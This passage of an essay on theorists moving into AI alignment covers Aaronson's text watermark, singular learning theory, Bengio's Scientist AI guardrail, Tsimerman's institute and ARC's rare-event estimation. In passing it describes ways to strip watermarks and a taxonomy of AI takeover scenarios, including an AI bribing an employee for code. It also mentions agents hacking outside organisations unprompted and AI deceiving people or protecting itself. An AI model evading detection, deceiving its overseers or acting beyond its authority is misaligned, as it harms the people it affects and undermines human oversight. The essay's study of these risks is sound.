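Peer review might also narrow a crowded field. Several large conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, 100 scientists, five of them very prolific, preferred papers close to their own interests. The more closely each scientist's share of the reviewing matched their share of submissions, the more the accepted papers clustered around the interests of those five. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by hand and present the result only as an illustration, but it shows that a field can narrow without anyone intending it when people who follow the dominant approach also judge everyone else's work.

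### Researchers who left the language conferences

Researchers in language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, now publish more of their work outside the field's own conferences and journals. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established researchers in the subject. Until 2020, about 76% to 80% of their papers on language appeared at the field's own venues, but by 2025 this had fallen to 63%. The share at general machine-learning conferences rose from 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Newcomers also shifted. Of those who started in 2019, 84% published most of their first three papers at language venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024.

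Sorting topics into broad categories, Jurgens attributes 58% of the gain at machine-learning conferences to researchers sending work on the same topics to different venues. With finer categories, researchers who left language venues had also changed topics more than those who stayed, and the topics that moved away from those venues included large language models and reasoning. So researchers did move towards popular topics, but by less than the conference figures alone suggest.

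Researchers had a reason to leave language venues for machine-learning conferences, where papers received 75% more citations than similar papers at language venues, and 118% more when Jurgens compared papers by the same author. The conferences may not account for the whole difference, because people may send their best work to the places they think most prestigious. Either way, an ambitious newcomer will see that papers get more attention at the conferences other researchers are moving to. The most cited researchers were the least likely to leave the language venues, perhaps because they had readers wherever they published.

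### A few newcomers or a crowd

Suppose 100 researchers are spread evenly over ten questions. If five outsiders arrive and each starts on a new question, the field then has fifteen. If instead 300 outsiders arrive and all join the two most fashionable questions, those two go from 20% of the researchers to 80%, although nobody has abandoned the other eight. A measure of shares, like the Gini coefficient, would show severe narrowing, but the 80 people on the other questions may be doing the same work as before.

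Whether they can carry on depends on the supply of posts, students and reviewers. If these are as scarce as posts were in American mathematics, the newcomers will push some of them out or into fashionable topics. Besides shrinking as a share of the discipline, the other subfields of computer science have lost people directly to AI.

The researchers who entered a subfield after its star died were more like the five outsiders. There were few of them, and they worked on existing questions but used ideas that the subfield had not been using. The émigré chemists were also few, but many Americans followed them into their specialities. A small group with unfamiliar knowledge can therefore draw many others into a field, which may be good for the field if its subject had been neglected.

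A young field can also be too open. Azoulay and colleagues point out that gatekeeping may help at the beginning, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on one another's work. Delbrück's phage treaty gave phage researchers such common ground, though it probably also made Avery's evidence about DNA easier to overlook.

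## Theorists who have moved into AI alignment

Several well-known theorists have taken up AI alignment since 2022. Scott Aaronson came from quantum computing, Daniel Murfet from algebraic geometry, Yoshua Bengio from deep learning (the study of large neural networks, which underlie today's AI) and Jacob Tsimerman from number theory. All four had established reputations of their own before they moved, unlike Delbrück, Rashevsky and most of the physicists in molecular biology, so they are better evidence about senior researchers. But Aaronson, the first of the four to move, did so only four years ago, whereas the émigré chemists had their largest effect on American patenting about twenty years after the Nazis dismissed them.

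### Scott Aaronson's watermark

Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, studies what quantum computers could do faster than ordinary ones. For years he had known people who worried about superhuman AI, and had thought the problem might be important but that nobody could do much about it yet. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he took leave to work on safety there. He planned to stay for one year but stayed for two.

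Aaronson's task was to find out what complexity theory could contribute. In a lecture that November he recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him for a mathematical definition of what it means for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson didn't have one, and worked instead on a question he could state exactly, which was how to tell whether a particular language model wrote a given piece of text. An answer would help catch cheating students, spammers and propagandists.

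His method hides a statistical signal in the model's choice of words.

1. *The model proposes.* A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability *p* for every possible next token, and ordinary software then picks one at random with those probabilities.

2. *A secret key supplies the randomness.* A pseudorandom function takes the key, the last few tokens and a candidate for the next one, and returns a number *r* between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the company can recalculate them at any time.

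3. *The software picks a winner.* It chooses the token with the largest *r*<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

4. *The company checks a text later.* It recalculates *r* for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)). A high total means that the model probably wrote it. The check requires neither the model nor the user's prompt.

Suppose the next token is "cat" with probability 0.7 or "dog" with probability 0.3. If *r* is 0.5 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", the software compares 0.5<sup>1/0.7</sup> = 0.37 with 0.9<sup>1/0.3</sup> = 0.70 and writes "dog". If *r* for "dog" is 0.6 instead, its value falls to 0.18 and the software writes "cat", even though "cat" has the smaller *r*.

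The exponent 1/*p* handicaps unlikely tokens by exactly the right amount. "Cat" wins whenever *r* for "dog" is below *x*<sup>3/7</sup>, where *x* is the *r* for "cat". Since *r* for "dog" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is *x*<sup>3/7</sup>. Averaging over all values of *x* gives

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *x*<sup>3/7</sup> d*x* = 1 / (1 + 3/7) = 0.7,

which is the probability the model wanted. The same holds for any number of tokens, so at any single step the watermark does not change how often the model uses each word.

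It does leave a trace in *r*. An unlikely token can be chosen only if its *r* is very close to 1, and the score in the last step is higher for such values. In text written by somebody else, *r* is unrelated to the words, so the score averages 1 per token.

| Probability the model gave the chosen token | Average score with the watermark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 |
| 1/4 | 2.08 |
| 1/10 | 2.93 |

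If the model always has two equally likely options, a watermarked text of 400 tokens has an expected score of 600. Human texts of that length would average 400 with a standard deviation of 20, so the watermarked text is ten standard deviations too high. Most writing is more predictable, so the watermark raises the score by less. If it adds only 0.1 per token, reaching ten standard deviations takes 10,000 tokens. If the model recites a famous poem, every token has a probability near 1, so there is nothing to detect.

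OpenAI's Hendrik Kirchner built a working prototype, but the company did not add it to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough texts. In a company survey, nearly a third of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI was also concerned that a user could remove the watermark by having another model reword the text, or by asking for a special character after every word and then deleting the characters. Deleting them changes the preceding tokens on which every *r* depends. The company also worried that the tool would stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language.

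Cryptographers soon took up the problem. In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir pointed out that Aaronson's method reuses its numbers whenever the same few tokens recur, so someone who sends the same prompt many times can notice that the answers vary too little. Christ, Gunn and Zamir defined an *undetectable* watermark as one that nobody without the key can tell from ordinary output, even after many queries, and built one that relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. Christ and Gunn later designed codes that survive random changes to a share of the tokens, including deletions.

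Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues showed that an attacker can eventually remove any watermark if they can tell whether a text is good and can make small random changes that keep it good. The attacker keeps changing the text until it is practically a random draw from all the good answers to the prompt, and few of those contain the watermark.

Google has gone further than OpenAI in using the idea. Its SynthID system watermarks text from its Gemini models by a different method, a knockout tournament between candidate tokens scored with secret numbers. In a test on about 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked text about the same. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. As of 2026, a watermark can confirm that a text came from Gemini, but text without one may still come from a model whose owner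 doesn't use watermarks, or from a downloadable model whose user has switched the watermark off.

Aaronson influenced which problems researchers chose, but mostly outside the core of alignment. A watermark helps to catch people who misuse a model and does not affect the model's goals. He brought an exact standard of evidence, with a calculable chance of a false alarm, and cryptographers tightened it as they had tightened definitions of encryption. He probably saved little time, because two months after his lecture John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published another scheme, which makes the model more likely to choose words from a secret, constantly changing part of its vocabulary.

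Like Dwork, who chose to limit the number of questions about a database, Aaronson replaced a hopeless question with a related one that could be answered. But nobody has answered Sutskever's question, and Aaronson's two years at OpenAI are some evidence that a first-rate complexity theorist cannot simply sit down and write the definition it requires. His time there was also closer to a secondment than a permanent move, since he returned to Texas in 2024, though he has kept working on alignment part-time.

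### Daniel Murfet and singular learning theory

Murfet was a pure mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. In 2023 he helped found Timaeus, an alignment research non-profit, and he later left the university to direct its research. Unlike Aaronson, he brought an existing theory, *singular learning theory*, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had been developing since the 1990s. Murfet and his colleagues argued that alignment researchers needed it.

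The theory is about how complicated a trained model really is. Statisticians have long used a formula that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. If a model has *d* adjustable parameters and learns from *n* examples, with an average error (or loss) of *L* per example, its overall score is roughly

*nL* + (*d*/2) log *n*,

and a low score is better. The second term is a penalty for complexity. But the formula assumes that every change to the parameters changes what the model does. In a neural network, huge numbers of different settings produce the same behaviour. Watanabe proved that for such models the score is instead

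*nL* + *λ* log *n*,

apart from smaller terms, where *λ*, the *learning coefficient*, is at most *d*/2 and can be far below it.

A toy example shows where *λ* comes from. Two models each have parameters *a* and *b* between −1 and 1, and the correct prediction is always zero. The first model's loss is *a*² + *b*², which is zero only when both parameters are zero. The second model multiplies its parameters together, as successive layers of a network do, and its loss is *a*²*b*², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The second model's zero-loss points form two lines that cross at a singularity, a kind of point that algebraic geometry has tools for studying.

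| Largest loss allowed | Share of settings that qualify when the loss is *a*² + *b*² | Share when the loss is *a*²*b*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

When the limit becomes 100 times stricter, the share falls by a factor of 100 for the first model but only about 7 for the second. The share shrinks roughly as the limit raised to the power *λ*, which is 1 for the first model (equal to *d*/2) and 1/2 for the second. With a million examples, the penalty is 13.8 for the first model and 6.9 for the second, and the smaller terms widen the gap. The second model is therefore simpler in effect, although both have two parameters.

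The formula also suggests why a network might change abruptly as it learns. Suppose a crude solution has *λ* = 5, and a better one has *λ* = 20 and a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example. The better solution's lower loss reduces the formula's total by 0.001*n*, but its higher *λ* adds 15 log *n*. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is 10 and the addition is 138, so the crude solution has the lower total. The better one takes over at about 180,000 examples. If harmful behaviour could take over in the same way after a long period of apparent good behaviour, developers would want advance warning.

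Nobody can calculate *λ* exactly for a large language model, but Edmund Lau, Murfet and colleagues found a way to estimate it near a given set of trained parameters. They move the parameters randomly nearby, while pulling them back towards low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is that rise multiplied by *n*/log *n*. With a million examples, a rise of 0.002 gives a *λ* of about 145. In simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, where mathematicians know the true value, the estimates are close to it.

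The most detailed measurements of language models are still of small ones. Jesse Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues tracked *λ* while they trained a model of about 3 million parameters. The curve divided training into stages. The model first learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and then how to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the same text. In some stages *λ* fell while the model was still improving, so its solution had become simpler. A later study measured *λ* for separate components and found that the curves had different shapes for components with different jobs.

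Lau and other researchers have also measured *λ* in Pythia, a family of public language models, some with billions of parameters. Models with a higher *λ* were harder to compress without losing accuracy, as expected if *λ* measures complexity. Lau spoke about description length and singular models at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, which ran for six weeks in late 2025.

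Critics think there is a gap between these measurements and alignment. The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that the theory explains why learning favours solutions with a low *λ*, but not why those solutions should be right about new cases. A model that always gives the same answer, for example, is very simple but usually wrong. Watanabe's theorems also describe an ideal statistician who weighs all possible parameters, whereas developers train networks by adjusting one set of parameters step by step. And the estimates depend on how far and how fast the parameters wander, so changes in *λ* are more reliable than its absolute value.

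The most serious gap is that *λ* measures a solution's complexity, not what it aims at. A model that tells the truth and one that tells users what they want to hear could have the same *λ*. To be useful for alignment, the method would have to flag a dangerous change that ordinary tests had missed, in a model large enough to matter. The published measurements show it can find known changes in small models.

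Even so, Murfet has already influenced which problems researchers choose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open question which quantities distinguish the kinds of solution that training can reach, including ones that may tend towards deception. It names *λ* as a candidate. Murfet's group studies how models' inner workings develop during training, while most research on those workings examines models that are already trained.

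Murfet's work rests on exact theorems, but nobody has proved that they apply to the models people use. Rashevsky's cell theory had the same problem, with the important difference that other laboratories can measure *λ* but could not measure Rashevsky's diffusion force. Murfet's central bet is that the geometry of these flat regions matters for safety. It is too early to tell whether this shows good taste or an algebraic geometer's fondness for singularities. His prestige among mathematicians has had some effect. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* names him as an organiser of the Sydney programme with the statistician Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, one of Australia's leading pure mathematicians.

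### Yoshua Bengio's change of agenda

Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, came from a field much closer to alignment. He helped develop deep learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. After ChatGPT appeared, he concluded that machines might match human intelligence within years instead of many decades, and that nobody knew how to control them. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems and began to redirect his research. He later stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the large AI institute he had founded, and in June 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory with about $30 million in donations.

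Bengio already knew the subject, so his case is weak evidence about what outsiders see. It does show what an eminent researcher can do for a neighbouring field. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, for which some thirty countries nominated advisers, and he was one of eight people on the planning committee for the research agenda in *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Other people also cite his standing to support their arguments. When Critch and Tsimerman (2025) list earlier warnings in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, they point out that Bengio and Hinton are Turing Award winners, and that the three most cited AI researchers in history signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

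Public concern would have grown without Bengio, because Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same dangers. Fewer people could have chaired the International AI Safety Report, because the job required someone who had the trust of both governments and AI researchers and was willing to spend years on committees.

Companies are building AI agents, which pursue goals in the world. Bengio thinks an agent more capable than people could come to protect itself or deceive them. In a February 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that only explains and predicts. One part generates theories that could account for the available data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories. It would have no goals of its own and would report its uncertainty when evidence is limited.

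One use of the Scientist AI would be as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if that probability were above a set limit.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 20% |
| C | 2% | 90% |

The average risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 20% + 0.02 × 90%, or about 3.5%. A more careful guardrail would use the highest risk predicted by any reasonably probable theory. If the cut-off for "reasonably probable" is 5%, the estimate is theory B's 20%. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues proved that under certain conditions such a cautious estimate is very unlikely to fall below the true risk. One condition is that the correct theory is on the list. Bengio's team tested the estimate on a toy problem in which some of a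 simulated agent's choices cause an explosion.

The results so far are some theorems, a small experiment and a design with well-known difficulties. Someone still has to define harm. Anyone can also turn a perfect predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge this danger and say society would have to control how people use the system. Companies might also prefer agents because they do more work, and then a safe predictor would help only if a law or a customer required it.

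Bengio already has a large influence on what governments and other researchers discuss, mainly because of his standing. His influence on rigor is limited to a few conditional proofs. His taste is harder to judge, because Scientist AI relies heavily on methods for sampling many possible explanations, which his group had developed before he turned to safety. That expertise may be exactly what the problem needs, or he may be favouring a familiar tool, as Schon's warning would lead us to expect. Only a larger working system can show which.

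### Jacob Tsimerman's announcement

Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, on 23 July 2026 at the age of 38. He is best known for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which says, very roughly, that when many points with special arithmetic properties lie in one geometric region, there must be a geometric reason. When someone asked the winners about their plans at the press conference that day, Tsimerman said he was going to work at OpenAI. Of the other winners, one planned to continue with differential equations, one planned to experiment with AI and one had no idea (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*).

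Tsimerman has given two reasons for the move: he thinks AI is dangerous, and he expects his old job to disappear. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a machine-learning laboratory. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he had already stopped taking graduate students. "When you're zoomed in, you just want to win," he said of research, and a machine that always gets there first takes away the point. In an interview ten days after he won the medal, TOE (2026) described him as grieving.

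Ben-David and Collins argued that Wundt left physiology because he lacked prospects there. Tsimerman is an unusual fit for this account, because he is at the top of his field but thinks the field itself has poor prospects. Mathematicians who object to what AI companies are doing agree with him about how fast AI is advancing. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) introduced a protest by 25 Fields medallists against the companies' methods, in which the medallists accept that models can now solve major open problems in many areas. If Tsimerman's forecast is right, number theory loses less by his departure than it would have ten years ago.

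#### The paper on extinction

Tsimerman had written about AI before he received the medal. His 2025 taxonomy with the AI researcher Andrew Critch is for people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask how. They call such an event *omnicide* and sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intended to kill.

| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and run the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve |
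| States | Drone fleets with pre-programmed red lines turn a border incident into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its own government releases a pathogen, with a vaccine only for its staff |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse the attack in a simulated world until it works |
| AI itself | A social media system bribes an employee for a more general AI's code, and the two take over |

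Every case of omnicide involving AI falls into at least one of Critch and Tsimerman's categories, and putting it in the first one that fits makes the categories exclusive. This is a mathematician's way of organising a subject, and it gives people who discuss AI policy a checklist. The logic guarantees that the list is complete, but it gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell which category deserves the most effort. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately left out solutions because someone would have to hold any power to prevent omnicide, and who that should be is a political question.

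#### What he thinks mathematics can do

In *AI Safety and Mathematics*, the summary of a talk, Tsimerman says that directing a superintelligent system so that it avoids catastrophe is extremely hard, even if governments and companies get security and policy right. He told Quanta that mathematicians could help to understand how groups of AI agents behave and to prove that such complex systems won't act in unintended ways. The stakes require "a very high level of assurance", which testing alone can't give, because a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try.

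A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and "won't act in unintended ways" isn't one yet. Tsimerman seems aware of this. He said in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that "we don't have the right ideas yet", and that mathematicians are comfortable in that position. He also wants a way to extract from the numbers inside a network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, published in Time on 30 November, Tsimerman (2026) argued more generally that mathematics gives a precise and reproducible understanding of the theory behind a technology.

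His record gives some reason for hope. He told Quanta that the "golden goose" in mathematics is to become expert in one area and carry that expertise to another where nobody has used it yet. He did this by taking tools from André–Oort into Hodge theory, a different branch of geometry, where he proved a conjecture in 2018 with Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe. Mulkay thought migrants do the same, though Hodge theory is much closer to number theory than AI is.

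His taste may suit alignment less well. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, summarises a post in which Tsimerman wrote that almost all of his research is solving problems. His main area is organised around a single open question, the Zilber–Pink conjecture, and would vanish if somebody proved it in general, whereas alignment has no such conjecture. Like the solvers at InnoCentive, Tsimerman has mostly worked on problems where everyone agrees what an answer looks like. His doctoral adviser, Peter Sarnak, insists that he also builds theories, and in alignment he will probably have to build them before he can solve problems.

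#### Objections to joining a laboratory

Rieger quotes Luca Ambrogioni, a machine-learning professor, who wrote, "It's like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager." The objection is that a great number theorist may be no better than anyone else at a different job. The pivot penalty supports this for the number theorist's first few papers in the new field, but it isn't evidence about his tenth year. Rieger also quotes the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, who suspects a competitive motive, because there is no larger prize left to win and with AI agents "the game is now being played very differently".

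Others see a contradiction in fearing that AI will cause extinction and then joining a company that is building it. Tsimerman announced his move within weeks of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic disclosing that their AI agents had hacked outside organisations without being told to. He has publicly welcomed a letter in which employees of such companies asked for the means to slow or pause AI development. A researcher inside one of these companies can study models and training runs that outsiders never see, which matters for anyone who wants to prove things about real systems.

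Access doesn't give a researcher control over what a company does, though. Aaronson had access too, but OpenAI did not release his watermark, partly for fear of losing customers. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, staff who trust the government gradually resign from robotics companies, until only the government's opponents are left. The scenario is an argument for cautious people to stay at such companies, but also a warning about how working there can change them. Bengio chose to build an independent laboratory, and Tsimerman soon did something similar.

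#### An institute in San Francisco

News broke on 8 September, less than seven weeks after the press conference, that Tsimerman had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. According to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026), Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, is providing an initial $10 million, and the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. MAISI is not affiliated with any AI company. The first full semester starts in January 2027.

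His public contribution since August has been an institute and an op-ed, and there is no theorem or experiment yet by which to judge his effect on the field's problems or its rigor. It is also too early to call his move a migration, because he is on leave from Toronto. His prestige has had the clearest effect, since newspapers that seldom cover alignment reported his move. But he is hardly the only reason mathematicians are taking an interest. In October, 32 of them met at Harvard and recommended partnerships with industry and government that would advance both AI safety and mathematics, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). AI's success in mathematics had given them plenty of reason to meet.

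MAISI will publish some of its work as lecture notes and blog posts to avoid waiting for peer review. Tsimerman told Be Giant that the institute has no interest in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped". Delbrück's circle did well with similar habits, but its members could repeat one another's experiments within days. Rashevsky's papers also skipped review, and were worse for it. Mathematicians are used to checking one another's proofs closely, but it is less clear who at MAISI will be able to tell when a correct proof addresses the wrong problem.

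## Recruiting theorists into alignment: proposals, programmes and objections

Alignment researchers were arguing about whom to recruit well before Tsimerman founded his institute. The best-known case for theorists is *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. In it, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compared most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He partly blamed this on the kind of people the field attracted, and wanted to recruit physicists instead.

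### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth's first argument is about which researchers stay in the field. He imagines Alice, who works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report the information it contains. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that guards a bank by predicting what its security cameras will show. If a thief tampers with a camera, the model may predict a peaceful picture even though it in some sense contains the information that the picture is false. After a few months Alice correctly decides that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He gets small but visible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Over the years the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not Bob's problem matters.

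Carol also works on latent knowledge, and notices that a tampered sensor would hide the failure of any method she tried. She sees nowhere to start and turns by reflex to an easier version of the problem. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that the problem would be impossible without some simplifying assumption.

According to Wentworth, some people do see where to start, especially physicists. He thought the work required roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree and cares little about credentials. In the comments on the post, he said he valued physicists mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. He thought progress usually starts when someone sees an analogy with a familiar subject and borrows its tools. Mulkay had described migration in much the same way fifty years earlier. But the field was recruiting mainly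 through the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Wentworth described the members as typical science undergraduates from typical universities.

He also wanted the physicists to form a mostly separate community, so that they would not pick up the existing field's habits.

### Is the easy problem the wrong one?

Wentworth assumed that most alignment research avoids the hard problems, and referred readers elsewhere for the argument. Many researchers dispute this claim. A critical reviewer of his post later replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on.

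History mostly supports the reviewer. Delbrück wanted to understand heredity, and spent years counting the holes that phages made in layers of bacteria. Dwork got round Dinur and Nissim's proof by assuming that nobody could ask enough questions for it to apply. By Wentworth's description she was flinching, because she added a simplifying assumption to a problem that was impossible without it, but the result was differential privacy. Switching to an easier problem can therefore be good taste or evasion, depending on whether the answer carries over to the harder one. Delbrück's did, because phage genes turned out to work much like other genes, whereas Aaronson's watermark does not change a model's goals.

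Theorists are also prone to the streetlight effect, because they look where they can prove things. Linderstrøm-Lang noticed that Rashevsky chose assumptions because they made the mathematics simple, and Crick and colleagues pursued the version of the genetic code that gave them a theorem. Recruiting more theorists might only replace one bias in the choice of problems with another.

The selection mechanism is still plausible. Lu and colleagues found AI's topics narrowing after 2017, and Jurgens found language researchers drifting towards popular topics at conferences where papers get more citations. This is evidence that people follow attention, but popular problems need not be easy or unimportant. There is less evidence for the flinch. Wentworth mentions a workshop in which people kept adding assumptions as they tried to solve a puzzle game on the first attempt. Those puzzles had solutions,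 whereas a researcher who gives up on an alignment problem may be right that nobody can solve it yet.

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, pointed out that most work in many fields is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. His disagreement with the mainstream is partly about time. He conceded that if he had about ten times as long as he expected, research on the inner workings of trained models might well be on course to handle the core problems.

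### Who comes in, and who can make a start

The critical reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 13% of that summer's 60 participants had a PhD and another 10% were studying for one. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) lists the backgrounds of former participants as 40% bachelor's, 40% master's and 20% PhD.

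These figures partly support both sides. Most of the alumni had a postgraduate degree, so it is wrong to call them undergraduates, but four in five had no PhD, so they could not have been postdocs. The figures don't show how many people came through student clubs, and because MATS selects its participants, the rest of the field may look different.

A physicist's training seems neither sufficient nor necessary. Rashevsky had a doctorate in theoretical physics, and Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, discovered nothing comparable after he took up biology. Crick had no doctorate when he changed field, Goldwasser and Micali were graduate students, and Luria, who had the idea for the fluctuation test, was a physician. Wentworth could answer that these last four had the skill without the credential, but then "physics postdoc" gives recruiters little help in deciding whom to invite.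 His main example was the crowd at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, which presumably did not include physicists who had looked at alignment and seen nothing they could do.

Other critics think that some of the core problems need philosophical work before anyone can treat them mathematically. Suppose an AI system chooses between actions A and B by working out what would follow from each. If its program is fixed and analysing it proves that it will choose A, then assuming it chooses B leads to a contradiction. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that B makes the system rich and that B destroys it. There is no agreed account of what *should* follow, and a theorist can't prove theorems about an idea that nobody has defined. Dwork's work on privacy is an encouraging precedent, since it began with conversations with a philosopher and led to a question that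 could be studied mathematically.

Like Rashevsky's, theory of this kind also lacks experiments that would show the theorists they had gone wrong. The older essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* objected that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from trial and error, so progress in alignment probably would too. That is good evidence about how people build such systems but weaker evidence about how to know they can be trusted, since people also designed ciphers by trial and error for centuries before anyone could define a secure one.

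### A separate community

Azoulay and colleagues' study of scientists' deaths gives Wentworth's last proposal some support. It found that outsiders entered a subfield more often after its star had died, and the researchers inferred that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Newcomers who can first talk among themselves may be bolder. The phage group, which had its own course and meetings, did well.

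But Rashevsky also had his own community and journal, and they protected him from criticism he needed. Other laboratories could repeat the phage group's experiments, but the group still paid too little attention to Avery's work on DNA. Holding separate meetings seems less dangerous than judging work by separate standards. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by Wentworth's praise but did not want the conference drawn into a culture war. He thought that if theory succeeded, it would do so by engaging with ordinary research on AI models.

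The organisers planned the first ILIAD, a five-day meeting in Berkeley in 2024, for more than 100 researchers. For its 2025 successor, ODYSSEY, they tried to give newcomers something to work on. Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, asked colleagues for open problems to present there, and had already received some from the Alignment Research Center and from a group that studies how incentives arise in AI systems. Kumar also planned to include singular learning theory, Murfet's subject. The conferences have given theorists a place to meet, but nobody has published how many changed field as a result.

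### The Alignment Research Center's problem

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, made theorists a more specific offer in 2023, when it invited applications from people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* describes a three-hour test of mathematical and computing puzzles, visits of one to three months, and salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 for most people. ARC expected to offer permanent jobs to about half of its visitors. Its theory team then had three permanent members and up to three temporary ones. ARC says the offer still stands and that visits now typically last ten weeks.

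ARC began with the problem of latent knowledge and has since moved to one that is easier to state. It wants to estimate how often a model will do something terrible without waiting for it to happen. The usual method is *sampling*, which means running the model on many random inputs and counting. This fails for very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is

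(10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>,

so a tester would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to see one catastrophe. A tester who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each from a few million runs and multiply. But if the conditions in fact always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, and multiplying has made it look a trillion times smaller. The tester therefore has to understand how the model works.

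ARC's researchers conjecture that such understanding can always compete with sampling. Under their *matching sampling principle*, someone who has enough information about a network's structure can estimate its average behaviour from its parameters, without running it, at least as accurately as by sampling. A single artificial neuron shows the idea. It passes on its input if the input is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is

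∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *x* · *e*<sup>−*x*²/2</sup>/√(2π) d*x* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

An estimate from 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.006, while calculus gives the exact answer without sampling. Deeper networks are harder because each neuron combines the outputs of many others, and its inputs no longer follow a simple curve.

*ARC progress update* reports progress on networks with random parameters and on trained networks with two layers. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* opens the work on random networks to the public and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on ARC's methods.

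This is a good problem to give an outsider. Like the problems on InnoCentive, it comes with a written test of success, and anyone can check an answer by sampling. Its weakness is that a random network has learned nothing. May's random food webs showed that complexity does not create stability, but ecologists then had to study real webs to find out what does. ARC would also need methods for the situations a deployed model meets, and an exact function that scores the model's outputs as good or bad. Writing that function is close to the task Aaronson could not complete at OpenAI. Some of ARC's projects for newcomers go beyond theory. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists experiments that test ARC's algorithms, and philosophical work on how to use its ideas to detect when a network behaves abnormally.

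### Government money

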